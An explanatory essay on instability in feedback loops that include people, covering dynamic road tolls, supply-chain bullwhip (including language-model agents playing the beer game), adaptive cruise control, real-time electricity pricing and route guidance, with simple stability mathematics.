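# Feedback between society and automated control systems, and the instabilities it can create

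## Feedback loops, and how people come to be inside them

In a feedback loop, a system's output becomes part of its later input. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, switches the heating on or off, and then measures the temperature that its switching has changed. For two centuries engineers built such loops mostly to control machines, such as engines, furnaces and aircraft. Software now runs loops that include people too. It changes the price of a road or a taxi ride, or switches off household heaters when electricity runs short, then measures how people responded and acts again. These loops can keep traffic moving or a power grid in balance, but they can also swing back and forth, move further and further in one direction, or collapse, even when every part works as its designers intended.

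### A toll that resets itself

Along seventeen miles of Interstate 405 east of Seattle, drivers can choose between free lanes and tolled express lanes. In *Value Pricing or Lexus Lanes?*, the economists Cook and Li (2024) describe how the pricing works, using source code the state shared with them. Wire coils in the pavement, roughly every half-mile, record how many vehicles pass and how fast they go. Every five minutes an algorithm uses these readings to set new prices, which electronic signs show to drivers just before each entrance. When the express lanes fill up, the price rises. Some drivers then stay in the free lanes, so the coils record fewer cars than they otherwise would have, and the algorithm uses that lower count to set the next price. From March 2024, the toll for drivers with a pass ranged from $1 to $15, according to *Take a look under the hood* (2024), a public explainer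 from Washington's transportation department (WSDOT).

In control engineering terms, the coils are the sensor. The set point is the value the controller is meant to hold, in this case a speed of at least 45 miles per hour for 90 percent of the tolled hours (strictly a floor, since higher speeds are acceptable). The difference between the set point and the measurement is the error. The pricing algorithm is the controller, and the price on the sign is its action. The algorithm controls the number of drivers who turn into the express lanes over the next few minutes.

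Stevens (2007), in *Control Systems in Engineering, Nature and Society*, adds that in every such loop, nobody can control a process better than they can measure it. Janson and Levinson, in *HOT or Not*, describe a Minnesota toll that shows this limit. Its software measured traffic only in the toll lanes, so a jam in the adjacent free lanes did not affect the price until it changed the traffic in the toll lanes.

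### Sign, gain, delay and damping

Feedback is negative when the response pushes against the change that caused it. More traffic brings a higher toll, which reduces traffic, and the lane drifts back towards its target speed. Feedback is positive when the response adds to the change. The same toll would produce positive feedback if drivers took a high price as a sign that the free lanes had jammed, and paid to escape. Each increase would then draw in more cars, the coils would register heavier traffic, and the price would go up again. The terms "negative" and "positive" don't mean bad and good here, and designers usually want negative feedback.

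Gain is the size of a correction relative to the error that prompts it. Under Minnesota's toll rule, as it stood in 2011 and 2012, the gain was higher in heavy traffic than in light traffic. The software reset the toll every three minutes. At densities of 19 or more vehicles per mile of lane, it added 25 cents for each extra vehicle per mile, so an increase of six vehicles per mile raised the toll by $1.50. In lighter traffic, an increase of any size raised it by 25 cents. The gain of the whole loop also depends on how strongly drivers react to a given price, which the agency does not set. Janson and Levinson note that drivers who hardly react are difficult to regulate, while small toll changes could produce erratic traffic if drivers react sharply.

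Delay is the time between a change and the moment the loop's response to it takes effect. Minnesota's software averaged density over the previous six minutes before it posted a price, and that price affected only drivers who had not yet entered the lane. Colorado's price changes also affect only drivers who have yet to enter, because a driver with a pass pays the price displayed at entry even if it changes a minute later, according to *Dynamic Tolling to start Nov. 25 on the I-25 South Gap*, a notice from the state's transportation department (CDOT). Some responses take far longer. WSDOT expects some drivers to respond to higher tolls by travelling at another time or carpooling, and people take days or weeks to rearrange a commute.

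A loop is stable if the system returns to its earlier state after a disturbance instead of moving further away from it. Suppose a concert lets out and cars pour onto the highway. In a stable loop, the toll rises, fewer drivers enter, the lane clears and the toll comes down again. Colorado's records are at least consistent with this. Benton (2026), in *FY 2026-27 Toll Rate Adjustment Technical Memo*, reports that all the state's express lanes under review met the federal standard of 45 miles per hour for 90 percent of the time in the year to March 2026. This is weak evidence for the feedback itself, because several of those lanes met the standard while charging by a fixed timetable with no live measurement. Hourly averages would also hide swings that last only a few minutes.

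Damping is anything that makes swings shrink over time. Minnesota's six-minute averaging damps the toll because a brief clump of cars barely changes the average, though it also adds delay, which is one drawback of damping. Another common form is a limit on how far the price can move in one step. On Colorado's I-70 Central lanes, the limit was $4.00 within a range of $1.55 to $6.00, so a single step could cover most of the range. In April 2026 staff proposed a new range of $1.65 to $7.00, and the table of proposed settings gives a new step limit of $5.35, which is the full width of the range, so the limit would not damp the price at all.

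Some controllers also respond to past errors. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* (2009) explains this with a car's cruise control. If the throttle opens only in proportion to the present error, the car settles slightly below the chosen speed, because the correction shrinks along with the error. Integral action adds up past errors, so even a small shortfall keeps increasing the correction until no lasting error remains. A toll with integral action would keep rising for as long as traffic stayed below 45. However, integral action tends to overshoot.

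All of this assumes that the controller can still adjust the toll. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online companion to a standard textbook, calls a system closed-loop while its parts influence each other in a cycle, and open-loop once something breaks the connection. The toll's minimum and maximum often break it. In the 2019 data that Cook and Li analysed, the algorithm's figure was below the 75-cent minimum in 42 percent of observations and above the $10 maximum in another 10 percent. So about half the time, somewhat heavier or lighter traffic might not have changed the posted toll. This is harmless at the minimum, because the road is clear, but drivers most need the loop to work when the toll is at its maximum. WSDOT found that speeds fell when tolls reached the maximum, and argued for raising it on that basis.

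### What counts as automated control infrastructure

The toll is an example of automated control infrastructure, which is software that repeatedly measures a population or a shared system and acts on it without a human decision in each cycle. Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues (2018) describe the general form in *On Classical Control and Smart Cities*. A controller broadcasts a signal, such as a price, to a large number of people or devices. Each responds in its own way and partly by chance. The controller then adjusts the signal using an estimate of their total use of some limited resource, without seeing what any one of them did. Their examples include parking spaces, shared bicycles, road space and electric heating that a supplier may interrupt.

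Much automation falls outside the definition. Payroll software runs every month without anyone deciding each payment by hand, but it only converts hours and rates into wages. It does not measure how employees responded to last month's pay in order to influence what they do next. If the employer let software raise the rate for a night shift until enough people accepted it, the staff would be part of a control loop. Housing decisions made by an officer who reads each application also fall outside the definition, because a person exercises judgement in every case. This is so even though applicants respond to the decisions and policy may shift as a result.

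The words "in each cycle" matter because people nearly always supervise or adjust the loop from outside. In Colorado, staff watch the express lanes in real time and can switch tolling off after a crash, the local broadcaster Denver7 reported. Others review the minimum toll, the maximum toll and the step limits once a year. These reviews form a second, much slower feedback loop around the first. On I-70 Central, for example, westbound speeds at 5 p.m. fell below 45 miles per hour 8.46 percent of the time, up by more than three percentage points in a year, and staff responded by proposing a higher maximum. Between reviews, the software alone sets the price every few minutes for everyone on the road.

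### The drivers control the toll

The toll and the drivers can each be described as controlling the other. Every car that enters the express lanes adds to the density that the coils measure, and so raises the price that the next drivers see. Together, drivers move the toll up and down all day, though none of them intends to and no single driver has much effect. This kind of link, in which two systems each respond to the other, is called feedback coupling. The agency keeps an advantage because it alone chooses the set point, the gain and the maximum.

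Coupling makes it hard to learn anything from watching the loop, as the Minnesota research shows. Janson and Levinson compared each change in the toll with the change in traffic over the following three minutes, across two years of records. Traffic tended to rise after the price rose. Where the result was statistically significant, a 10 percent higher price went with roughly 3 to 8 percent more demand, whereas earlier studies of tolls had found that higher prices deterred drivers. One explanation they discuss is that drivers read the toll as a signal of congestion ahead, which would be the positive feedback described above. But a three-minute gap hardly separates cause from effect. The same pattern could appear as rush hour builds, if traffic rises, the price rises in response, and traffic keeps rising for reasons unrelated to the price.

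They also ran three field experiments, in which the operators changed the price schedule without telling drivers. The most consistent one lasted five weeks on Interstate 394 and charged a higher toll than before at the same density. The average price was 39 percent higher than a year earlier and density was 8 percent higher, whereas in a comparison period just before the experiment, density had been 6 percent lower than a year earlier. This fits the idea of the toll as a signal. In the other two experiments, the direction of the effect depended on how it was measured, and in all three the traffic still fed back into the price.

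Cook and Li found a way to separate the effect of price on traffic from the effect of traffic on price. Washington's algorithm computes an exact price, then rounds it to the nearest quarter. A computed toll of $3.12 appears on the sign as $3.00 and one of $3.13 as $3.25. The traffic behind the two is practically identical, so any difference in what drivers do must come from the price. When the price rounded up, about 1.5 fewer vehicles entered per five minutes, against an average of 17.2. Cook and Li put the drop at about 6 percent, but those two figures make it nearer 9. So on this road, raising the toll by a quarter keeps drivers out, and the feedback is negative. This is better evidence than the Minnesota comparisons, but it concerns another road and a much smaller change in price. It leaves open whether a sudden jump of several dollars would attract drivers who took it as a warning.

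### How a loop can go wrong

Engineers met the hazards of feedback long before software controlled machines. In the 1780s James Watt fitted his steam engines with a governor, a pair of balls on a spinning shaft that swung outward as the engine sped up and closed the throttle through a linkage. Some governors "hunted", meaning that the engine repeatedly sped up and slowed down without settling. In "On Governors" (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out when a disturbance to such a machine dies away and when it grows. In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener named the study of control and communication "cybernetics", from the Greek word for a steersman, partly in honour of Maxwell's paper, since "governor" descends from the same word. He applied it to animals as well as machines and, more cautiously, to societies. Economists of the same period began to ask whether a government could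 steer an economy by such methods.

Each of the governors Maxwell studied controlled a single engine. A feedback loop that runs through thousands of people can fail in more ways than an engine can, and all of these failures can happen without a broken part.

- Oscillation: the controlled quantity swings to either side of a value, like the water in a shower when an impatient bather keeps turning the tap before the last turn has reached the shower head. Gain and delay together determine whether the swings die out.
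- Runaway: movement in one direction feeds itself, as when rising prices lead workers to ask for higher wages, which push prices up further.
- Synchronised surges: many separate people or devices make the same move at the same time because they follow the same signal, as when viewers across a country put the kettle on at half-time in a televised final.
- Unpredictable treatment of individuals: the total stays on target while one person's share depends on luck or on where they happened to start, so that of two neighbours with the same heating contract, one may lose power more often only because her heater was on when the scheme began.
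- Cascades that outlast their trigger: one failure brings on the next, most easily where tight coupling leaves no slack between them, and the trouble persists after the first fault has gone, like a motorway jam that is still there an hour after a truck has towed away the stalled car.

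## Overcorrection: how gain and delay produce oscillation

Overcorrection occurs when a correction carries a system past its set point, as when the impatient bather turns the shower tap too far. This happens even though the valve and the bather's sense of temperature both work. A one-line equation is enough to find the gain and delay at which the resulting oscillations start to grow instead of dying out.

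### The simplest loop

Suppose a controller acts at regular steps, and each correction is some multiple k of an error it measured earlier:

next error = present error − k × (error d steps ago)

Here k is the gain and d is the delay, counted in steps. With no delay, each step multiplies the error by 1 − k, so a gain of 0.5 halves the error and a gain of 1 removes it in one step. With a gain between 1 and 2, the system overshoots but each swing is smaller than the last, while above 2 each swing is larger.

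A one-step delay changes this a lot. The table shows what happens to water that starts 10 degrees too hot. In the delayed runs, the water was also 10 degrees too hot one step earlier.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1.2, no delay | 10 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k = 0.3, one step | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.13 | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
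| k = 1.2, one step | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 | −10.1 | −25.5 |

The first and third runs have the same gain, and in both the water is only 2 degrees too cold after one step. Without delay, the next correction responds to those 2 degrees, but with delay it still responds to the original 10 and cools the already cold water by another 12 degrees. From then on, every correction is large and badly timed. The second run has the same delay but a quarter of the gain, and it settles with a barely noticeable overshoot.

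American Scientist points out that the swings in a real shower grow only until it alternates between the hottest and coldest water available, when the average temperature may be exactly right. A toll with a minimum and a maximum would likewise end up alternating between the two.

We can find the limit for any delay by assuming that each error is z times the one before. Substituting this into the equation gives z^(d+1) − z^d + k = 0. The error dies away if every solution z, which may be a complex number, has a magnitude below 1. At the limit of stability, one solution lies on the circle of radius 1, at some angle θ. Rearranging the equation gives z^d × (z − 1) = −k, and the two sides must have the same magnitude and angle.

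- Length: z − 1 has length 2 sin(θ/2), so k = 2 sin(θ/2).
- Direction: z^d contributes an angle of dθ and z − 1 contributes θ/2 + π/2. Together they must make π, the direction of a negative number, so θ = π/(2d + 1).

The other angles that satisfy the second condition give larger values of k, so stability first fails here. The loop is therefore stable for gains between 0 and 2 sin(π/(2(2d + 1))). The upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, about 0.62 with two, 0.28 with five and 0.15 with ten. Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, writes the same condition with a cosine and credits it to Levin and colleagues and to Kuruklis.

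The angle also gives the period of the oscillation. At the limit, one full cycle takes 4d + 2 steps. When the delay is one, that is six steps, as in the third run above, where the water is coldest at steps 2 and 8.

For longer delays the limit is close to π/(2d + 1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the gain a designer can safely use. Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, derived this limit for the training of neural networks, where software repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The "learning rate", which sets the size of each adjustment, acts as the gain, and there is a delay when many computers share the work because some adjustments are based on out-of-date numbers. They trained an image-recognition network without delay until it settled, then added various delays and learning rates and recorded whether it moved away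 from its solution. The largest learning rate at which it remained there fell in inverse proportion to the delay, as the formula predicts. In their calculations the same relation held when the delay varied at random. The rule therefore works in a system much more complex than a single equation, although this system did not include people.

### Does faster software remove the delay?

Software can read a sensor and compute a response in a fraction of a second, where a clerk might have taken a week. One could object that automation should therefore make loops more stable, because it shortens delays.

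Faster measurement and computation can remove only part of the delay. American Scientist makes a similar distinction about economic policy, where collecting statistics faster looks easier than making a policy take effect sooner. On a toll road, new sensors don't get a driver to the next entrance any sooner, or shorten the two weeks another driver may need to arrange a carpool.

The equation also shows that running the same loop faster can make it unstable. Suppose each change in traffic reflects the error from ten minutes earlier. If the toll resets every five minutes, that delay is two steps, and the highest stable gain is 0.62. If the operator upgrades the software to reset the toll every minute, the same delay is ten steps, and the limit drops to 0.15. A gain of 0.5, which was stable before the upgrade, would then be more than three times the limit.

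With the gain retuned, the faster toll performs slightly better than the slow one. The limit is a correction of about 12 percent of an error per minute for the slow version and about 15 percent for the fast version. It never passes 16 percent, however often the software acts, because it depends on the drivers' ten-minute delay. An operator who has paid for faster equipment may be disappointed, and raising the gain is the obvious way to get a visibly quicker response.

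The objection is stronger for loops without people, since the whole delay may then shrink. But the remaining delay can still matter, as the tests of automatic cruise control described later show.

### Swings that grow along a chain

When several controllers are connected in a chain, with each one's output serving as the next one's input, small swings at one end can become large swings at the other, even if each controller would settle down on its own.

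The bullwhip effect is the growth in the swings in orders along a supply chain, from customer to factory. In a simple example that ignores delivery times, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each aim to keep one week's worth of orders in stock. Customers have been buying 4 units a week and now buy 8. The retailer must replace the 8 units it sold and add 4 to its stock, so it orders 12. The wholesaler's orders have now jumped from 4 to 12, so by the same reasoning it orders 20. The distributor then orders 36 and the factory schedules 68. A rise of 4 units in customer demand has become a rise of 64 at the factory. The following week the retailer orders only 8, the wholesaler orders 4, and the distributor and the factory order nothing.

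Delivery times make the problem worse, because each firm then has to keep track of goods it has ordered but not yet received. The standard way to study this is the beer game, a management exercise from the 1960s in which four players run a supply chain. Each player's only decision each week is how much to order from the next firm up the chain. Holding stock and filling orders late both cost money, and the players try together to keep the chain's total cost down. Orders and shipments take time to arrive, only the retailer knows what customers bought, and the players are not allowed to talk to each other. In the standard version, customers buy 4 units a week for four weeks and 8 a week from then on, so demand changes only once.

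Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, which a management journal published in 1989, used the game as an experiment. The players produced large oscillations in orders and stock, and these had the same pattern from one team to the next. He modelled their decisions with a simple rule:

order = expected sales + a × (shortfall in stock) + b × (shortfall in goods on order)

Goods ordered but not yet delivered are the "supply line". A retailer that wants 1,000 units a week from a supplier who takes six weeks to deliver should always have 6,000 on order. Sterman found that the rule explained the players' behaviour well, and that they failed to take proper account of the supply line. He compares them to a hungry diner who, until his first meal arrives, orders another each time the waiter passes.

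The equation from the start of this section shows why ignoring the supply line matters so much. If a manager ignores it (b = 0) and corrects a fraction a of the shortfall each week, stock follows that equation exactly, with a as the gain and the delivery time as the delay. If goods take effect two steps late, correcting more than 62 percent of the shortfall each week produces growing swings. With four steps, the limit is 35 percent. If the manager instead counts goods on order as if they were already in stock, giving both shortfalls the same weight (b = a), each order raises the combined total as soon as the manager places it. The delay then drops out of the decision, and the limit on a returns to 2, even though deliveries take as long as before.

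Most of the players blamed outside events for cycles that their own orders had caused. Sterman suggests that this stopped them learning, since a manager who believes that customers cause the swings will try to forecast customer demand better.

### Language models play the beer game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language models and compared them with more than 100 students who had played the game under the same conditions. With no special preparation, the newer models had lower average costs than the student teams, by 33 percent for GPT-5 mini and 77 percent for Qwen-3 4B, while older models' costs were roughly twice the students'.

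The averages hide large differences between games. Each model played the same 25-week game 30 times, with the same customers and the same instructions.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Spread (standard deviation as a share of the average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

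Long and colleagues traced the spread to the orders. In the Qwen-3 games, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, but the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences also widened over the weeks, because an unusual order in week 3 leaves unusual stock levels in week 6. They call this the "agent bullwhip". It refers to differences between runs, while the classic bullwhip effect refers to swings within one run, but both grow along the chain.

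They then held customer demand at 4 units every week in every run. Orders still varied, most of all near the factory. Since demand never changed, the variation must have come from within the supply chain.

The instability remained when Long and colleagues reduced the randomness in the language models' answers by taking the most common answer out of 10 tries, or out of 100. They attributed it to poor ordering rules, including overreaction to unfilled orders and neglect of goods already on the way, the same mistake people make. Telling the models what was in the pipeline helped little and often made the bullwhip worse, so the problem was how they used the information. Training Qwen-3 on thousands of simulated weeks, with rewards based on cost, helped far more, as the table's last row shows.

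*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) offers a different explanation of the bullwhip, attributing it to friction between players who reason at different depths, some reacting only to their own figures and others thinking about the whole chain. The results of Long and colleagues fit this only partly. Four copies of the same model still produced the effect, so a mixture of abilities isn't necessary, though better reasoning about the chain clearly reduced it. All three models in their table date from 2025, and newer ones may do better without training.

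### Cruise control in a row of cars

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen distance behind the one in front. Radar or a similar sensor measures the gap and the other car's speed, and software brakes or accelerates. Changes of speed pass along a line of such cars much as orders pass along the supply chain. Engineers call the line "string stable" if a disturbance shrinks on its way from the first car to the last, and "string unstable" if it can grow.

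Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. A lead car followed a set pattern of speeds while the test car followed it under automatic control. They used the recordings to fit a model of each car's behaviour at its shortest and longest following distances. All fourteen fitted models were string unstable.

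Researchers checked this on the road for one of the car models, using eight cars. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 miles per hour, and seven identical cars followed with cruise control on. Each braked harder than the one ahead. By the seventh, the dip of 6 miles per hour had grown to 25, and that car fell below the system's minimum speed and handed control back to the driver. If each car magnified the dip by the same percentage, the increase was about 23 percent per car. The fitted mathematical model had predicted a smaller drop that would have left the last car under automatic control.

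These loops have delays even though they involve no human reaction time. The fitted sensor delays ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds, and the longest may be underestimates because the search stopped at one second.

Delay in the sensors doesn't fully explain the result, however. In the fitted model, a car's acceleration is

p × (gap − desired gap) + q × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

where p and q are gains, and the desired gap grows with speed by a time T, the following time. Setting the sensor delay to zero, one can show that no disturbance grows from car to car if pT² + 2qT is at least 2. For the cars in the road test, that sum comes to about 0.59, and none of the fourteen cases reaches 0.9. They would amplify some disturbances even with instant sensors, because the cars respond too weakly. A car that brakes gently at first lets the gap close, and then has to slow to below the leader's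 speed to open it again.

A higher gain on the speed difference would help here, but only up to the point where the sensor delay makes it dangerous. In the single loop, by contrast, turning the gain down was always safe. A longer following time also helps. In simulations with the fitted models, nearly all the cars amplified the dip faster at their shortest following-time setting than at their longest.

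Even when a cruise control system is unstable in this sense, not every small disturbance becomes a jam. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier test of a 2015 electric car. It found that car's system string unstable too, but moderately long lines of such cars could still damp some disturbances. Neither test compared the systems with human drivers, who also amplify each other's braking. The paper on the seven-car tests warns that commercial cruise control might still be an improvement on people.

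### Automated cars that damp traffic waves

Human drivers can create stop-and-go waves without an accident or bottleneck. This is easy to see on a ring road with no entrances, exits or lane changes. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern et al., 2017) describes experiments in which people drove round a ring until waves appeared, and then one car switched to automatic control. In one test, traffic flowed fairly smoothly for 161 seconds before the first strong wave appeared. With the wave present, fuel consumption was 64 percent higher than before and 19 percent fewer cars passed each minute.

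Once the automated car took over, it kept a steadier speed and let the gap in front of it absorb some of the variation. Across three tests, the variation in speed fell by 50, 55 and 81 percent. Traffic flow rose by 14 and 10 percent in two of the tests but fell by 2.5 percent in the third. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that in a run with one automated car among twenty others, the wave returned when that car went back to human driving at the end.

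Open roads are a harder test. From 14 to 18 November 2022, a group of universities ran 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues on Interstate 24 near Nashville, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) analysed the traffic around one of these cars, in one of the highway's four lanes, using roadside cameras that tracked every vehicle nearby. In dense traffic, speeds around the car varied less over time and differed less between neighbouring vehicles. This supports the ring-road result outside the laboratory, but less firmly, because highway traffic may also smooth out for other reasons. The analysis also covers only one car's surroundings, so it doesn't show how all 100 cars affected the road as a whole.

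The commercial and experimental systems are both automatic and measure the traffic ahead. A commercial system is designed to keep its driver at a chosen distance from the car in front, while the experimental cars follow rules chosen to smooth the traffic behind them.

### Telling a loop's own swings from outside ones

Data can swing even when a control loop is stable. Traffic rises and falls every day because people work similar hours, and demand for heating follows the weather. A controller may be responding well to these outside cycles. People can also mistake cycles they cause for outside ones, as Sterman's players did when they blamed customers. Lowering the gain can reduce oscillation that the loop itself creates, but it won't remove an outside cycle such as rush hour.

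The best evidence comes from holding the outside world still. That is what Long and colleagues did when they fixed demand at 4 units, and what a ring road does by removing junctions. Swings that persist under those conditions must come from inside. Long and colleagues also give a formula for the mixed case, in which demand does change. It splits the variance of an order into two parts:

total variance = variance of the average order across different demand patterns + average variance of orders when demand is the same

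The first part reflects customers, including any amplification of their changes, and the second reflects the players' own decisions. Separating the two requires many runs of the same history, which is easy in a simulation but impossible for a real firm.

Operators can test whether a feedback loop is causing swings by changing the loop and seeing whether the swings change, even where nobody can rerun past events. The traffic wave on the ring road disappeared when one car's controller was turned on and returned when it was turned off, which is strong evidence that the drivers' responses to each other sustained it. Operators could also lower the gain for a few weeks or alter the delay. A swing caused by the loop should then shrink or change its period, while one that follows the working day should keep the same timing.

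Even without an experiment, the period of an oscillation can help show whether feedback is causing it. With one step of delay, the simple loop completes a cycle about every six steps, so a toll that resets every five minutes would rise and fall about once every half hour. Few outside causes have that period. Analysts need readings every few minutes to detect it.

But the two causes often work together. The simple loop with one step of delay and a gain of 0.9, just below the limit of 1, settles if left alone. If an outside disturbance pushes it up and down by one unit in a six-step rhythm, the swings build up to ten units. At a gain of 0.3, the same disturbance produces swings of only about 1.4 units. An analyst who matched the swings to the outside rhythm would correctly trace them to the disturbance, but could miss that the higher gain had made them seven times larger.

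## When people respond to an automated signal

Many households pay the same price for electricity at every hour of the day, whatever it costs to generate. When they all cook dinner, the wholesale price rises, but they don't use less in response, so the loop is open. A supplier that starts charging them the current price closes the loop, because the price then affects how much they use. As with drivers and a toll, how strongly they respond is part of the loop's gain, and it can change even if nobody changes the software.

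### A new electricity price every five minutes

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, worked out when such a loop is stable. In their model, an operator runs the electricity market in short intervals, which last five minutes in most of the United States. The operator knows what generators charge but not what electricity is worth to each consumer, so it has to forecast demand. Each interval then goes as follows:

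1. The operator forecasts that demand will be the same as in the interval that has just ended. Some of the forecasting methods in real use are variations on this.
2. It sets the price at the cost of generating the last unit needed to meet the forecast.
3. Consumers see the price and decide how much to use.
4. Their use becomes the forecast for the next interval.

If the price starts too high, consumers cut back. The operator then expects low demand and sets a low price, and consumers use more than it expected. Each forecast is wrong because the operator ignores the effect of the new price on demand.

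The size of the swings depends on elasticity, which is the percentage change in a quantity when the price changes by 1 percent. Suppose the elasticity of demand is 0.4 (ignoring the minus sign) and that of supply is 0.5. A price 10 percent too high cuts demand by about 4 percent. Generators reduce their output by only half a percent for each 1 percent fall in price, so to match the lower demand the operator has to set a price about 8 percent below normal. If both elasticities stay constant, the rule is exact in logarithms:

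next deviation = −(elasticity of demand ÷ elasticity of supply) × present deviation

Here the deviation is the logarithm of the price minus the logarithm of the price at which supply and demand balance. The table gives it in hundredths, which are close to percentage differences when the deviation is small.

| Interval | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand elasticity 0.4, ratio 0.8 | 10 | −8 | 6.4 | −5.1 | 4.1 |
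| Demand elasticity 0.6, ratio 1.2 | 10 | −12 | 14.4 | −17.3 | 20.7 |

The two rows could describe the same town before and after its residents buy batteries and thermostats that follow the price automatically. The generators and the operator's software are the same in both. In the simple loop of the previous section, the gain would be 1 plus this ratio, so the stability limit of 2 corresponds to a ratio of 1.

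### What the model proves

Because real elasticities vary with the price, Roozbehani and colleagues define the maximal relative price elasticity as the highest ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity across all prices. They prove that if it is below 1, the market settles at its balancing price from any starting point.

The theorem does not establish whether the market is stable when the maximum is above 1. The paper's introduction goes further and describes the market as eventually unstable above 1. That is correct when both elasticities are constant, as in the table. But the paper also contains a market that is stable with a maximum of 2, because some of its consumers use a fixed amount whatever the price. To prove stability in such cases, the theorem allows other versions of elasticity, which weight price and quantity differently. The market is stable if the maximum is below 1 in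 any one of these versions.

Fixed demand helps because it lowers the elasticity of total demand. In that example, the responsive consumers have an elasticity of 2 and the generators an elasticity of 1. When half of all consumption is fixed, total demand also has an elasticity of 1, and the market is at the limit of stability. With more fixed consumption, the swings die out.

A small trial of real-time pricing is therefore unlikely to cause trouble, and Roozbehani and colleagues say concern should begin when a large part of the population faces the live price. A successful trial is poor evidence about a national scheme, because each new participant raises the elasticity of total demand and the trial can't show where the limit lies.

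A stable market can still be very volatile. The paper's upper bound on volatility is proportional to 1/(1 − ratio). In the constant-elasticity version, a disturbance that alternately raises and lowers the price by 1 percent builds up to swings of about 5 percent at a ratio of 0.8, and 20 percent at 0.95. In one simulated day with prices every five minutes, volatility, measured as the sum of proportional changes from one interval to the next, was 51 times as high with real-time pricing as without it. In a milder case, it was 2.3 times as high.

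Averaging demand over several past intervals to improve forecasts did little to stabilise the market in the simulations. If the ratio was above 1.05, no such average stabilised it from every starting price. Averages could stabilise it at ratios up to about 3 when the price began close to balance.

### Would a real market behave like this?

The model leaves out several features of real markets that could steady the price. The most powerful is probably letting consumers submit demand curves, which state in advance how much they would buy at each price. The operator could then find the price at which supply and demand balance without guessing, and the loop in the table would disappear. But few households could write down such a curve, and Roozbehani and colleagues doubt that an operator could learn their preferences in real time. They also point to a model by Cho and Meyn in which prices still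 swing even though the operator knows everything, because generators can only change their output so fast.

Price caps, such as a toll's maximum, limit the swings without ending them. In the table's unstable row, a cap 15 points above balance would leave the price alternating between 15 points above and 18 points below.

Forward contracts, which fix the price of some electricity in advance, may calm the loop, depending on whether the buyer can resell what it doesn't use. Suppose a factory has bought its evening supply at 10 cents a unit, which protects its budget if the live price suddenly rises. If it must use the electricity or lose it, the rise gives it no reason to cut back, so demand responds less to price and the loop is calmer. If it can sell what it doesn't use at the live price, it has as much reason to cut back as a factory with no contract.

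Consumers' demand also depends on how much they have used recently. A family that puts off the laundry because the price is high will want to do it soon, even if the price stays high. Zhou, Roozbehani and colleagues (2016) modeled this effect in *Stability Analysis of Wholesale Electricity Markets under Dynamic Consumption Models*. They found that the market can be stable over a wider range and settle faster when consumers respond to their own past consumption as well as past prices, provided that departing from their normal use is enough of a burden.

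Batteries weaken that last condition. A home battery can charge at one price and discharge at another without the family noticing, so it can respond to price differences too small for people to act on themselves. Roozbehani and colleagues therefore expected storage and automatic devices to raise the elasticity of demand. They based this prediction on theory and simulation, but the size of the effect depends on how many devices follow the price and how quickly, which can only be measured on real networks.

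Car chargers can produce a surge even when the price changes only twice a day. Suppose 1,000 cars each need three hours of charging at 7 kilowatts, and a cheap rate runs from midnight to six. If every charger starts at midnight, demand jumps by 7 megawatts and drops by the same amount at three. Spread evenly over the six hours, the same charging would need only 3.5 megawatts, which is why some schemes give chargers random start times. A fixed timetable like this is an open loop. If the supplier moves the cheap hours in response to the new peak, charging will shift too, creating a slow closed loop.

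### Route guidance

Travel time can play the same role as price. Suppose 1,000 drivers an hour choose between two equal roads, and each road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars. If they split evenly, everyone takes 15 minutes. Now suppose 600 of them follow an app that shows the previous hour's travel times, while the other 400 split evenly out of habit. If Road A was slightly quicker last hour, all 600 take it. It then carries 800 cars and takes 18 minutes, while Road B takes 12. An hour later the app's users all take Road B, and the times swap. Although the app's times for the previous hour are correct, its users always take 18 minutes, while the drivers who ignore it average 15.

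These swings never shrink, because even a tiny difference sends every user to the same road. If drivers instead responded in proportion to the difference, the swings could die out. Suppose that for each minute of reported difference, the quicker road gets 40 more drivers than it would in an even split. If Road A has 100 cars more than an even split, it is two minutes slower than Road B, and an hour later it has 80 fewer than an even split. If the response were 60 drivers per minute of difference, Road A would have 120 fewer, and the swings would grow. Each swing is 0.8 times the size of the previous one in the first case and 1.2 times in the second, the same multipliers as in the two electricity markets.

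*Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas* describes this problem in a traffic simulation. The software simulated the traffic, moved some trips to whichever route had been quicker, and simulated it again. Sometimes the slow and fast routes changed places from one round to the next. When the oscillation became obvious, the researchers discarded the latest plan and re-routed a smaller share of trips, which lowered the gain.

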